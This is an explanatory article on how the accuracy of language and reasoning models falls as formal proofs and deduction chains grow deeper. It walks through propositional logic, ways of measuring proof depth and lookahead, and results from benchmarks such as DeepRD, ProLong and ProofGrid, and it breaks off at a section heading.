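# How language model accuracy falls as formal proofs need more steps

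## Proofs, inference steps and how complexity is counted

A formal proof is a list of statements, each either given at the start or derived from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A program can therefore check any formal proof line by line. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do very well on short proof problems but make more mistakes on longer ones, and the decline is often sudden. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested several models, including DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, and found that accuracy dropped abruptly once problems were complex enough. Judging such a result requires a little logic and close attention to how complexity was measured, because researchers measure it in different ways.

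### Propositional logic

Many of the tests use propositional logic, the simplest of the standard logics. Its basic units are atoms, which are letters such as A or B that each stand for a statement that is either true or false. Connectives build larger formulas from atoms. ¬A means "not A", A ∧ B means "A and B", A ∨ B means "A or B, or both", and A ⇒ B means "if A then B". A ⇒ B is false only when A is true and B is false. It is weaker than it sounds in English, because it does not imply that A causes B.

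An argument is valid if its conclusion is true under every assignment of true and false to the atoms that makes all its premises true. Validity depends only on the argument's form. For example, "Tom is tall and thin" formally entails "Tom is tall", and the same holds for any other adjectives in place of "tall" and "thin". "Tom is thin" does not formally entail "Tom is not overweight", because that inference depends on what the words mean. Both examples come from *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026), which introduces ProofGrid, a set of tests in which models write and check proofs made of bare symbols. ProofGrid's problems make good worked examples.

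An argument with *n* atoms has 2ⁿ possible truth assignments, so one could test it by checking them all. Three atoms give eight assignments, nine give 512, and twenty give more than a million. A proof reaches the conclusion without checking every assignment.

### Rules, assumptions and cases

The best-known inference rule, modus ponens, lets one conclude B from A and A ⇒ B. Most of the remaining reasoning uses two other rules. The first proves an "if" statement, A ⇒ C, by assuming A and deriving C. One can then write down A ⇒ C and close the assumption, which logicians call discharging it. Statements that depend on the assumption can't be used after that. The second rule, proof by cases, starts from an "or" statement. If A ∨ B holds, and C follows from A and also from B, then C holds.

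A short proof from ProofGrid's language manual uses all three. Its premises can be read as statements about a tank: if a valve is open, the tank fills (A ⇒ B); if the valve is not open, the pressure rises (¬A ⇒ C); and if the pressure rises, an alarm sounds (C ⇒ D). The goal is to prove that the tank fills or the alarm sounds (B ∨ D).

```
1   A ∨ ¬A                      always true
    assume A
2       B                       modus ponens
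3       B ∨ D                   because B
    discharge: A ⇒ (B ∨ D)
    assume ¬A
4       C                       modus ponens
5       D                       modus ponens
6       B ∨ D                   because D
    discharge: ¬A ⇒ (B ∨ D)
7   B ∨ D                       by cases
```

The B on line 2 holds only while A is assumed, so citing it on line 5 would be an error. The proof has seven steps, or nine if one counts the discharges, so even in a simple example the count depends on a convention.

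Logicians call a system with moves like these natural deduction. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Deduction*, Gerhard Gentzen and Stanisław Jaśkowski independently devised the first formal versions in the 1930s as an alternative to the older Hilbert systems. A Hilbert system has a few patterns for axioms and, typically, modus ponens as its only rule, with no assumptions to open and close. It can be described very briefly but is rather hard to use.

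Take the statement P ⇒ P, which is about as obvious as logic gets. In natural deduction one assumes P, observes that P holds, and discharges the assumption. The Hilbert proof takes five lines, shown here as they appear (with different letters) in Metamath Proof Explorer's *adh-minim-idALT* (2023), an entry in an online library of computer-checked proofs:

1. P ⇒ (Q ⇒ P), an axiom
2. P ⇒ ((Q ⇒ P) ⇒ P), an axiom
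3. (P ⇒ ((Q ⇒ P) ⇒ P)) ⇒ ((P ⇒ (Q ⇒ P)) ⇒ (P ⇒ P)), an axiom
4. (P ⇒ (Q ⇒ P)) ⇒ (P ⇒ P), by modus ponens from lines 2 and 3
5. P ⇒ P, by modus ponens from lines 1 and 4

Textbooks often use this example, and Metamath Proof Explorer's *idALT* lists several that print the standard version step for step. Beginners get stuck at line 3 because very little about the goal suggests it. Natural deduction and Hilbert systems for ordinary propositional logic prove the same statements, but they differ in how many lines a proof takes and how hard it is to see which line should come next.

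### One chain, two disguises

One division of ProofGrid contains eight families of problems, the easiest of which consists of chains of implications. One such problem is to derive A9 from A1. The left column of the table gives its premises in plain form, and the right column gives an equivalent of each, disguised with the kind of rewriting that Arkoudas and Batzoglou use to make such problems less trivial.

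| Plain premise | Rewritten premise |
|---|---|
| A1 | A1 |
| A1 ⇒ A2 | ¬A2 ⇒ ¬A1 |
| A2 ⇒ A3 | A2 ⇒ A3 |
| A2 ∧ A3 ⇒ A4 | ¬A2 ∨ ¬A3 ∨ A4 |
| A3 ∧ A4 ⇒ A5 | ¬A5 ∧ A3 ⇒ ¬A4 |
| A5 ⇒ A6 | A5 ⇒ A6 |
| A2 ∧ A5 ∧ A6 ⇒ A7 | A6 ∧ ¬A7 ⇒ ¬A2 ∨ ¬A5 |
| A4 ∧ A7 ⇒ A8 | ¬A8 ∧ A7 ⇒ ¬A4 |
| A6 ∧ A8 ⇒ A9 | A6 ∧ ¬A9 ⇒ ¬A8 |

In the plain version, each statement follows from earlier ones. A1 implies A2, A2 implies A3, A2 and A3 together imply A4, and so on to A9.

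In the rewritten version, modus ponens cannot be applied at first because A1 does not match the left-hand side of any premise, so the argument has to be indirect. If A2 were false, A1 would be false too, but A1 is given, so A2 is true. A3 follows as before. The fourth row now offers three options, and A2 and A3 rule out two of them, leaving A4. The statements are derived in the same order as in the original version, but each step takes more work.

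### Depth and length

Proof length is the total number of inference steps, while proof depth is the number of steps in the longest chain from the given facts to the conclusion. If deriving each new atom counts as one step, the proof of A9 has length 8 and depth 8, because every step needs the result of the one before it.

Depth and length belong to a particular proof, and the same theorem can have very different proofs, so a stated depth needs to specify which proof it describes. Arkoudas and Batzoglou show this with a slightly shorter chain that ends in A8. They translated a proof by contradiction from Vampire, an automatic theorem prover, into their own notation, where it had 16 intermediate results. They give its depth as 12, which includes a final arrow that they add by convention; without that arrow, the longest chain has 11 steps. They then wrote a direct proof of the same theorem,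 under the same rules, in 8 steps. One step lies off the main line, so the direct proof has a depth of only 7.

When the steps of a proof form a chain, its depth and length grow together. Length grows faster than depth when a conclusion depends on several results that each need their own proof.

```
                 G
            /         \
         L1             L2
        /  \           /  \
      M1    M2       M3    M4
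```

Each label in this tree is one inference step that draws on the two statements beneath it, and the steps in the bottom row draw on the premises. The tree has a depth of 3 and a length of 7. Each added layer increases the depth by one and roughly doubles the length, so a tree of this shape has a length of 15 at depth 4, 1,023 at depth 10, and 1,048,575 at depth 20.

Sometimes a prover can avoid the explosion by reusing results. ProofGrid has a family of problems shaped like pyramids, in which each block is a task that can be done in two ways, and each task above the bottom row depends on the two beneath it. The goal is to prove that the top task can be done. A proof by cases can go through every combination of ways to do the bottom row, which means 8 combinations for a pyramid of height 2, with three tasks at the bottom, and 2,048 for height 10. A better proof works upwards and shows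 once, for each task, that it can be done one way or the other. Each of these results is a lemma, which later steps can cite without proving it again. Height 2 takes three lemmas and height 10 takes 55, each with four small cases. For tall pyramids, a solver that doesn't find this method needs a far longer proof for the same problem.

The pigeonhole principle holds that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole gets at least two pigeons. *Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026) uses a harder variant, in which each pigeon may enter only certain holes, because its proofs can be exponentially long.

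### Branching and lookahead

Branching is the number of possible next steps at a given point. In the plain chain from A1 to A9, it is always 1. Suppose we add eight useless premises: A1 ⇒ B2, B2 ⇒ B3, and so on up to B8 ⇒ B9. The prover can now move from A1 to either A2 or B2, and nothing nearby shows which is right. If it extends both chains by one step per round, it finds out only in the eighth round, when it reaches A9. The proof still has eight steps, but the lookahead, which is the number of rounds of search needed to tell which next step is correct, has risen from 1 to 8.

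Rameshkumar and colleagues took this measure from earlier work by Saparov and colleagues. They preferred it to the plain distance between start and goal, because in an unbranched chain a model can pick the right next step without searching at all. Under their definition the lookahead of any such chain is 1, even if the chain has a thousand links. Their own illustration uses nonsense words. Fae is *inesam*. Everyone who is *inesam* is both *appddi* and *imuack*. Anyone *appddi* is *moeodf*, and anyone *imuack* is *detmi*. To prove that Fae is *detmi*, the next step must be that Fae is *imuack*, and it takes two rounds of search to see why. The example has two branches and a lookahead of 2. ("Branches" in their paper means the options at the starting point only.)

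Lookahead measures how hard it is to choose a step, not how many steps there are. A thousand-step chain still takes a thousand correct steps to write out in full. A model could be good at choosing steps and bad at carrying out a long chain of them, or the reverse, so a test that raises lookahead and a test that lengthens the chain may reveal different limits in the same model.

### Why "20 steps" is not a fixed quantity

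The count of 8 for the plain chain assumes a rule that can apply a premise such as A2 ∧ A3 ⇒ A4 to A2 and A3 in one step. Strict modus ponens needs the left-hand side as a single formula, so the proof must first join A2 and A3 into A2 ∧ A3, which adds a step. If the joining rule takes two formulas at a time, the chain needs six of these extra steps, and its length rises from 8 to 14. The rewritten version is even longer because it uses indirect arguments.

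ProofGrid has two proof languages. One has 24 named inference rules. The other replaces them with a single word, "from", which lets a model state any conclusion that follows from up to five earlier formulas. A program checks that the conclusion does follow. With "from", both versions of the chain take 8 steps. Arkoudas and Batzoglou introduced "from" because fully detailed proofs of their harder problems would be unreasonably long, and because mathematicians also tend to write "this follows from" without naming a rule.

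The gap is much wider in systems built for serious mathematics. Metamath spells out every small step, while Lean, a popular proof assistant, has commands called tactics that can run a whole decision procedure. Arkoudas and Batzoglou note that a single line of Lean might correspond to thousands of steps in Metamath. Computer scientists solved the equivalent problem for algorithms by agreeing on simple reference machines and counting operations on those. Deduction has no such agreed standard. One could in principle expand every proof into some fixed low-level system and measure the result, but that number might not match how difficult a person finds the proof.

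Tong and colleagues, working in Lean, instead define depth as the number of distinct proof states a prover passes through on the way to a verdict, including abandoned dead ends. They argue that this better reflects the real amount of computation, since nobody knows the shortest route in advance. The choice is sensible, but 20 of their steps could be a short proof with a lot of backtracking, while 20 links in a ProofGrid chain are 20 new facts. A curve that falls as the count rises is informative within one study, but comparing numbers across two studies is of little use without checking what each one counted.

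### How a language model writes a proof

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute how likely each possible next token is, then picks one and adds it to the text. If the prompt demands only "true" or "false", the answer may be the first token, so the model cannot write down A2 before deriving A3.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Developers usually train it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. DeepSeek's R1 is a reasoning model made this way from an ordinary language model called V3. The intermediate text, called the reasoning trace, gives the model a place to record lemmas, try a branch and back out of it. To isolate the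 effect of the trace, Tong and colleagues trained the same base models in two ways, one to give a verdict at once and the other to write a proof first. A trace is still ordinary generated text, so it can contain steps that do not follow. When Tong and colleagues checked the traces against Lean, some correct verdicts came with invalid proofs.

Short problems no longer distinguish between strong models. Arkoudas and Batzoglou surveyed the established logic tests written in simplified English and found that those with a known depth require at most 8 steps, and that top scores on them are already close to the maximum. It is still unclear at how many steps beyond that range a given model's accuracy falls, and how steeply. Where models from different developers fail at similar points, it is also unclear what they have in common that would explain it.

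## Testing how accuracy falls along chains of deductions

To find where a model starts to fail, researchers need problems that can grow deeper without changing in other ways. The first tests of deduction for language models were too shallow to show this. In 2020 Peter Clark, Oyvind Tafjord and Kyle Richardson published RuleTaker, in which a model reads facts and rules in simple English and decides whether a further statement follows. ProofWriter (2021) kept that set-up and stopped at a depth of five. PrOntoQA (2023), by Abulhair Saparov and He He, uses chains of modus ponens, also with at most five steps.

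Models soon scored near the maximum on these tests. In *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) tested models on PrOntoQA problems of one, two and three steps, made harder by irrelevant statements and premises that are false in the real world. The answers are true or false, so guessing scores 50%. Among the models of December 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 47% and GPT-4 83%. GPT-4o, from the August 2024 group, averaged 93%. When prompted to work forwards from the facts, GPT-4 and all three August 2024 models scored between 95% and 98%. Because the newer models barely beat a well-prompted GPT-4, McGinness and Baumgartner concluded that progress had stalled, but scores that high left little room for measurable improvement.

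ProofWriter's problems were shallow, but their depth labels were accurate. Test generators usually write a proof of the desired depth first, then give the model the proof's premises along with some irrelevant ones. These premises may allow a shorter, unintended proof. *Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) identified the steps that appear in every possible proof of a problem under a stated set of rules. ProofWriter's depth-5 problems have 4.7 such steps on average, while depth-5 problems in FLD×2, a later collection, have about two.

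### DeepRD

Rameshkumar and colleagues built the Deep Reasoning Dataset, or DeepRD, to go far beyond five steps. They released it in October 2025 with 2,220 problems and a program that can generate more at any size. Each problem starts as a graph, which is a set of points joined by one-way links. The program draws a correct path from a start to a goal, then adds one or more false branches of about the same length:

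```
          A1 ──> A2 ──> goal
        /
  start
        \
          B1 ──> B2 ──> B3
```

The goal appears only in the third round of search, so the lookahead is 3. The program then attaches extra points to make the graph less regular, undoing any addition that would lower the lookahead. It numbers the points at random and discards the graph if there is a second route to the goal. Lookaheads range from 2 to 800, with 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches at the start and ten problems for each combination.

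Rameshkumar and colleagues turned each graph into two tasks. In path finding, the model receives the links as pairs of numbers, such as (5, 3) and (3, 6), and has to write out the whole path. In proof planning, the model receives the same links as sentences about made-up adjectives, as in the earlier Fae example, and has to give only the next step of the proof.

Path-finding and proof planning measure different abilities. The correct path in these graphs has as many links as the lookahead, so a path-finding problem with a lookahead of 100 requires the right choice at the start and 100 correct links in the answer, while proof planning requires only the choice. Rameshkumar and colleagues also made chains of 2 to 1,536 links with no branches.

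They tested two ordinary language models, DeepSeek's V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, and three reasoning models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o3. The versions date from August 2024 to May 2025. As a baseline, they used the hard problems from NLGraph, an older graph test. These problems have an average lookahead below 2. R1 scored 96% on them and o3-mini 99%, compared with 79% for V3 and 75% for GPT-4o.

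On DeepRD's path-finding problems, every model's accuracy dropped abruptly and ended at zero. The drop came at a lookahead of roughly 100 to 200, sooner when there were more branches. The reasoning models stayed accurate at larger lookaheads than V3 and GPT-4o did. Because o3 was expensive to run, Rameshkumar and colleagues tested it only on small subsets. At lookaheads of 300 and 512, it solved 10% of the problems with two branches and none of the others. There were only ten problems for each combination of lookahead and number of branches, so 10% may be a single correct answer.

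The models did much better on plain chains, but their accuracy still fell when the chains were long, unless the prompt listed the links in order. A plain chain has no branches, so choosing the wrong branch can't fully explain the failures.

In proof planning, the reasoning models failed much earlier, at a lookahead of about 16 to 32. This is surprising, since the answer is a single made-up word. Rameshkumar and colleagues did not isolate the reason, but the prompts are much longer with sentences than with pairs of numbers. The sentences also follow eight different patterns, so a model has to recognise the same relation in several wordings.

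Huang, Nickell and colleagues have since shown that this limit depends on training (*Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, 2026). They trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on DeepRD-style problems, gradually increasing the lookahead. Without writing out any reasoning, the model chose the next step with 98% accuracy on new problems with lookaheads of up to 256. This result covers one narrow task that the model had practised at length, but it shows that a lookahead of 32 is not a general limit for language models.

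### Why accuracy settles at one over the number of branches

Accuracy in proof planning levelled off at around one half with two branches and around one quarter with four. Guessing would give about the same results, because a model that can't tell which of B branches leads to the goal can still name one of the options at the start, and it will be right one time in B.

Suppose a model really finds the correct branch in a share *k* of the problems and guesses in the rest. Its accuracy is then

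*k* + (1 − *k*) / B

If *k* is zero, the formula reduces to 1/B. Under this formula, an accuracy of 75% means that the model finds the answer in half of the problems when there are two branches, but in 73% of them when there are 16.

GPT-4o had the highest apparent accuracy on this task, yet it averaged fewer than ten tokens per answer. Rameshkumar and colleagues suspect that it was guessing more often than the others. V3 wrote long justifications, which may have kept it from guessing outright. The full o3 model used many tokens at lookaheads of 300 and 512, but its accuracy was still near the guessing rate.

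In path finding, by contrast, guessing scores close to 0%, because a model that guesses the first link correctly still has hundreds more to write. The same failure to find the right branch can therefore appear as 50% accuracy in one chart and 0% in another, so a flat line at 50% is not evidence of partial ability.

Rameshkumar and colleagues also tested models on real mathematics, using proofs from the NaturalProofs collection. They changed one detail in one line of a proof, such as "closed interval" to "open interval", and had the models look for the error. Accuracy dropped sharply as the proofs got longer. It also dropped on unchanged proofs, where the right answer was "no error", and they describe the collection as noisy. These results agree with those on generated problems but add little evidence for them.

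### How ProLong generates its problems

ProLong, which Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, introduced in October 2026, takes away the need to search. Its problems are small programs in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. A Prolog program is a list of facts and rules, and a user asks whether some statement follows from them. The program below uses the same rules as one of their depth-4 examples, with readable names in place of letters:

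```
may_borrow(P, B)  :-  loanable(B, P), adult(P).
loanable(B, P)    :-  in_stock(B), member(P).
member(P)         :-  registered(P).
registered(P)     :-  has_card(P).

in_stock(atlas).   adult(ana).   has_card(ana).

?- may_borrow(ana, atlas).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and capital letters stand for any person or book. The last line is the query. Ana may borrow the atlas if it is loanable to her and she is an adult. The list of facts includes that she is an adult. The atlas is loanable to her if it is in stock, which is also a listed fact, and she is a member. She is a member if she is registered, and she is registered if she has a card, which is another listed fact. The longest chain from the query down to a fact passes through four rules, so the depth is 4. A model also has to account for the first rule swapping the order of person and book.

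The generator builds such programs from the top down:

1. It picks a query that should be provable, and a depth N.
2. It writes one rule for the query, with a random number of conditions, most often about two.
3. It gives one condition a depth of N − 1, which guarantees a chain of the full depth, and gives each of the others a random depth between 0 and N − 1.
4. It treats every condition in the same way, always with a new name, until the depth reaches 0 and the condition becomes a fact.
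5. It copies all the facts for a second set of objects and alters one of them, so that the same query about those objects fails.
6. It shuffles the rules and facts.

In the library example, step 5 might add a second reader, Ben, and a second book, but put someone else's name on Ben's card. The query about Ana would still succeed, but the one about Ben would fail.

Only one rule can establish each statement, so a solver never has to choose between rules or back out of a dead end. The programs contain no loops or negation. Al-Negheimish and colleagues made 100 programs at each even depth from 0 to 22. Each program has one provable and one unprovable query, for a total of 2,400 problems, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The team checked the labels with an ordinary Prolog interpreter, which took about half a second on the largest programs.

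| Depth | Median rules | Median facts | Median input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 133 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 197 |
| 4 | 9 | 26 | 351 |
| 6 | 23 | 66 | 690 |
| 8 | 51 | 138 | 1,329 |
| 10 | 95 | 268 | 2,543 |
| 12 | 202.5 | 544 | 4,939 |
| 14 | 319.5 | 869 | 8,319 |
| 16 | 666 | 1,788 | 17,059 |
| 18 | 1,052.5 | 2,814 | 26,037 |
| 20 | 1,820 | 4,855 | 45,870 |
| 22 | 2,424.5 | 6,381 | 62,071 |

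Most rules have several conditions, so the proofs are trees, although Al-Negheimish and colleagues describe them as simple chains. A proof of the provable query uses every rule once, so the column of rules also gives the proof length in rule applications. A proof takes about 95 rule applications at depth 10 and about 1,820 at depth 20. Reading "fails beyond depth 10" as "fails after ten steps" therefore underestimates the proof length these models can handle by a factor of about ten. Only about half of the facts matter to any one query, because the other half concern the second set of objects.

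### ProLong's results

Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested eight reasoning models released between February and April 2026: GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.7 from Anthropic, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6, Qwen3.6-27B, and two sizes of Qwen3.5. They set reasoning effort to high for models that had the setting.

All eight models were nearly perfect on shallow problems, so unfamiliarity with Prolog does not explain their errors on deeper ones. Four of the open models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the three Qwen models) averaged 98% at depth 4, 90% at depth 6, 84% at depth 8 and 70% at depth 10. Beyond depth 10, most of the eight approached 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with GPT-5.5 as far as depth 12, fell sharply between depths 14 and 16, and was close to guessing at depth 22. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to depth 16 and still scored 67% at depth 20.

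GPT-5.5's score of 67% was clearly better than the 50% expected from chance, since the margin of error with 200 problems per depth is six or seven points, but for practical purposes the model was already unreliable. Deeper programs are also longer, and in a follow-up experiment with programs of constant length, Al-Negheimish and colleagues found that depth and length both lower accuracy.

### The drift towards "unprovable"

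The models' accuracy fell to 50% because they answered "unprovable" more and more often as the problems got deeper, not because they guessed at random. Half of the queries at every depth were provable. In Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, the tendency became pronounced beyond depth 10, and by depths 16 to 18 nearly all their answers were "unprovable". The tendency was milder in GPT-5.5. The two Qwen3.5 models mostly failed by running out of tokens before they answered instead.

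At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly rejected 91 of the 100 unprovable queries and wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable ones, so it got at most 94 of 200 right, or 47%. If the test had contained only the unprovable queries, the model would have scored 91%.

Al-Negheimish and colleagues suggest that the models are "effectively giving up" when a proof becomes too long to follow. A simpler explanation may be that the models occasionally miss facts. A "yes" is justified only if the model finds every fact that the proof needs, and at depth 22 there are about 3,000 of those. If it misses even one, anywhere in the tree, the facts it has found don't prove the query, and it should answer "no". Occasional misses would therefore produce more and more negative answers as the trees grow, even if the model never gave up on longer proofs.

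GPT-5.5's mistakes fit this explanation fairly well. OpenAI provides only summaries of the model's reasoning, which Al-Negheimish and colleagues examined at depth 22. When GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected a provable query, the summary typically showed a correct start to the derivation, followed by a false statement that a necessary fact was missing from the program.

They also audited the correct rejections. An unprovable query fails because of one altered fact, so a model that has really done the work should be able to name it. GPT-5.5 correctly answered "unprovable" 84 times at depth 22, and the summaries break down as follows:

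| Reason in the summary | Answers |
|---|---|
| Named the fact that was actually missing | 34 |
| Blamed something else that could in fact be proved | 21 |
| Gave a vague or incomplete argument | 15 |
| Gave no reasoning, only the answer | 14 |

Only 40% of GPT-5.5's correct answers came with the correct reason, compared with 11% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose full traces are public. The GPT-5.5 figure may be somewhat too low, because a summary can leave out a fact that was in the full trace. Al-Negheimish and colleagues also used GPT-5.5 to sort the explanations and checked only a tenth of them by hand. Neither problem gives much reason to credit the reasoning in the 21 answers that blamed a nonexistent gap. Those answers were right by luck, because the program had a gap somewhere else.

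Other tests show similar patterns. In *QMFOL* (2026), which generates problems in a simple logic of objects and their properties, accuracy fell as the logic became more complex and differed systematically between types of answer. Juran and colleagues found an even closer match when they generated 600 problems with up to 20 planned steps, all of them necessary. Models had to decide whether a statement followed from the premises, contradicted them, or did neither. The table shows accuracy on the problems where the statement followed from the premises or contradicted them.

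| Model | 1–3 steps | 4–7 steps | 8–12 steps | 13 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, low effort | 89% | 40% | 13% | 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 90% | 45% | 22% | 13% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, low effort | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With three possible answers, random guessing would score about 33%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored far lower on long proofs because it kept answering "neither" on the grounds that a premise was missing. In every error that Juran and colleagues traced by hand, that premise was in the text.

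### When accuracy barely falls

The other two models in that table hardly declined. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made no mistakes, while its larger relative V4-Pro broke down on ProLong. The two results are compatible because ProLong includes longer proofs. Twenty steps in the test by Juran and colleagues are 20 rule applications, about as many as ProLong has at depth 6, where the open models still averaged 90%. The DeepSeek models may start to fail only on proofs longer than those in the shorter test.

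In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) tested 16 open-weight models on plain chains of 1 to 128 implications. All the models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. At 128 implications, 14 of the 16 scored between 95% and 100%. The other two, both distilled from DeepSeek's R1, scored 85% and 70%. Islam and colleagues conclude that the length of a chain is not the main difficulty.

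This test may not have measured chain-following at all. The correct answer to every problem was "True", so a model that always answered "True" would have had a perfect score. The seven models without special reasoning training all scored 100% at 128 links, even though the limit of 128 tokens per answer left no room to write out the chain. When Islam and colleagues added a premise that contradicted the chain and counted "Indeterminate" as correct, the same seven models scored zero or almost zero, and usually still answered "True". Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the test needs a better balance of correct answers to distinguish following the chain from answering "True" by default.

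Results from much larger models strengthen this doubt. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), three models from DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron had to combine facts from the prompt with written reasoning switched off and 16 decoy chains mixed in. They were right at least 94% of the time with up to three links. At six links, Kimi's model was right 29% of the time and the other two did no better than guessing. A model with 7 billion parameters is therefore unlikely to follow 128 links without writing out its reasoning, though the decoys do make the *ImplicitHop* task harder. DeepRD's plain chains test length better, because a model has to write out the whole path and can't get it right by giving a habitual answer.

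### Which models these findings cover

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from April 2026, are the strongest models with published results on deep proofs. DeepRD's results cover models at least a year older. As of early December 2026, no published test appears to measure accuracy against proof depth for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 or Google's Gemini 4. DeepRD and ProLong both have public code, so anyone with the budget could run them.

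The closest recent work, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), tested 18 models, including Gemini 4 Carbon, on 544 elementary questions, only eight of which concern logical deduction. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. They averaged 86% on a stricter measure, which requires 16 correct answers out of 16 across four versions of the same task. Most of the remaining errors involved images, so the results are weak evidence about logic. Still, the newest models make occasional mistakes on easy questions, and even rare mistakes could matter in a proof with 1,820 rule applications.

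## Testing whether models can write complete propositional proofs

A correct yes-or-no answer is weak evidence of correct reasoning. In ProLong, for example, GPT-5.5 sometimes gave the right answer for the wrong reason. A model is much less likely to succeed by guessing when it has to write a 20-line proof and a program checks every line.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou measured how much models' scores fall when they must find the error in a flawed proof, not just reject it. They gave 24 models 300 short proofs, half of them flawed, and asked whether each proof was correct and, if not, where the first error was. GPT-4o's verdicts were right 51% of the time, no better than chance. When a rejection counted only if the model had also identified the error, its score fell to 23%. OpenAI's o3 fell from 92% to 82% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 97% to 94%, so grading verdicts alone helped the weaker models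 most.

On a second set of mostly longer proofs, DeepSeek-V3 and xAI's Grok-3 rejected all 300 proofs, 247 of which were sound. Each model located the error in only one of the 53 flawed proofs.

In mathematics, a correct final answer is also weak evidence that the full solution is correct. Arkoudas and Batzoglou cite an analysis by Mahdavi and colleagues (2025), who examined models' solutions to olympiad problems by hand. When OpenAI's o1 gave a correct final answer, its full solution was correct only one time in eight.

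Asking a model for a proof removes most of the benefit of guessing, but the model can also fail by not following the proof language's rules exactly. Much of ProofGrid's design tries to distinguish these failures from bad reasoning.

### A proof language that fits in a prompt

Arkoudas and Batzoglou introduced ProofGrid in November 2025 in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of Language Models With Formal Proofs*. Their extended 2026 report covers 24 models, which they ran between April 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced even the newest of these, so the scores do not measure the best models of December 2026.

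The first two proof-writing tasks use NDL, the language with 24 named rules. Here is an NDL proof of A ⇒ C from the premise A ⇒ (B ∧ C):

```
assert premise-1 := (A ==> (B & C))
# Goal: (A ==> C)

assume A {
  (B & C) BY mp on premise-1, A;
  C BY right-and on (B & C)
}
```

The rule `mp` is modus ponens, and `right-and` takes the right-hand half of an "and" statement. The closing brace discharges the assumption, which leaves A ⇒ C. The model writes the formula that each rule should produce before the word `BY`. The checker applies the rule itself and rejects the proof if it gets a different result.

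The prompt describes the whole language in a few pages, with examples. Arkoudas and Batzoglou chose an unfamiliar language because some models were trained on a great deal of Lean, so a good score in Lean might reflect familiarity with its commands. The drawback is that every model makes some mistakes because it is new to the language.

### Strict and lenient checking

Gemini 2.5 Pro failed one proof because of how it grouped a conjunction. It had to prove a long implication, and the plan it explained in English was sound. Early in the proof, it applied `left-and` to a statement of the form P ∧ Q ∧ R.

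```
How NDL groups it:          P & (Q & R)     left half: P
How the model grouped it:   (P & Q) & R     left half: P & Q
```

The model tried to use the rule to derive P ∧ Q, but the rule produced P. P ∧ Q does follow from P ∧ Q ∧ R. However, the prompt had specified how the conjunctions were grouped, so a checker that follows the rules exactly has to reject the proof at that line, even if the rest is correct.

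Arkoudas and Batzoglou therefore mark every proof twice, first with a strict checker that enforces all of NDL's rules and then with a lenient one they call "instrumented". The lenient checker adds missing brackets and semicolons, treats ¬¬A as A, ignores the order of the two halves of an "and", and accepts `left-and` where the model should have written `right-and`. It still rejects a line that doesn't follow from what the proof has established so far.

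One of GPT-5's failures was of this more serious kind. The symbol ⇔ means that two statements have the same truth value, and the goal was to derive A ∧ C from four premises:

1. (B ⇔ C) ⇒ (C ∧ (B ∨ ¬A))
2. B ⇒ A
3. A ⇒ ¬(B ⇒ ¬C)
4. (A ⇒ B) ∧ (¬C ∨ A)

The difficult step is proving A. Suppose A is false. Then B is false by premise 2, and C is false by the second half of premise 4. B and C have the same truth value, so premise 1 gives C, which is a contradiction. A must therefore be true, and premise 3 then gives C. GPT-5 instead tried to prove A directly from ¬C ∨ A, using proof by cases. The case where A holds is trivial, but the case where ¬C holds doesn't lead to A, so the proof would fail even if its notation were corrected.

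Across 400 proofs, the lenient checker made 41 repairs for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 2,770, or about seven per proof, for the open model Hermes 4.

The lenient score is a better estimate of how often a model finds a valid argument, but only the strict score matters if another program has to accept the proof exactly as the model wrote it. Arkoudas and Batzoglou are unsure how leniently to treat mistakes in NDL. They note that even a brilliant logician would make mistakes in a new language at first, but also that NDL is very simple and looks much like languages the models already know.

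### Small problems

The easier task, PL1-PW, has 400 problems built from random formulas. Half of them have separate premises, and the other half combine the premises into one long "if" statement. The median problem has only three atoms, which allow eight possible truth assignments. For each problem, Arkoudas and Batzoglou recorded the shortest correct proof that any model wrote. The median length of these proofs was 19 lines, and nine in ten had no more than 36.

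Claude Opus 4.5 scored 99% under lenient checking and 93% under strict checking. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% and 92%, and GPT-4o scored 15% and 10%. Lenient checking raised scores by 19 percentage points on average, and by as much as 39 for the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1, which went from 21% to 60%. It made little difference for the best models, which made few slips, or for the worst, whose arguments were rarely valid even after the slips were repaired.

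When Arkoudas and Batzoglou started work in late 2024, they worried that this task might be too hard for language models. Within about a year, the best models had mostly solved it.

### Faulty circuits

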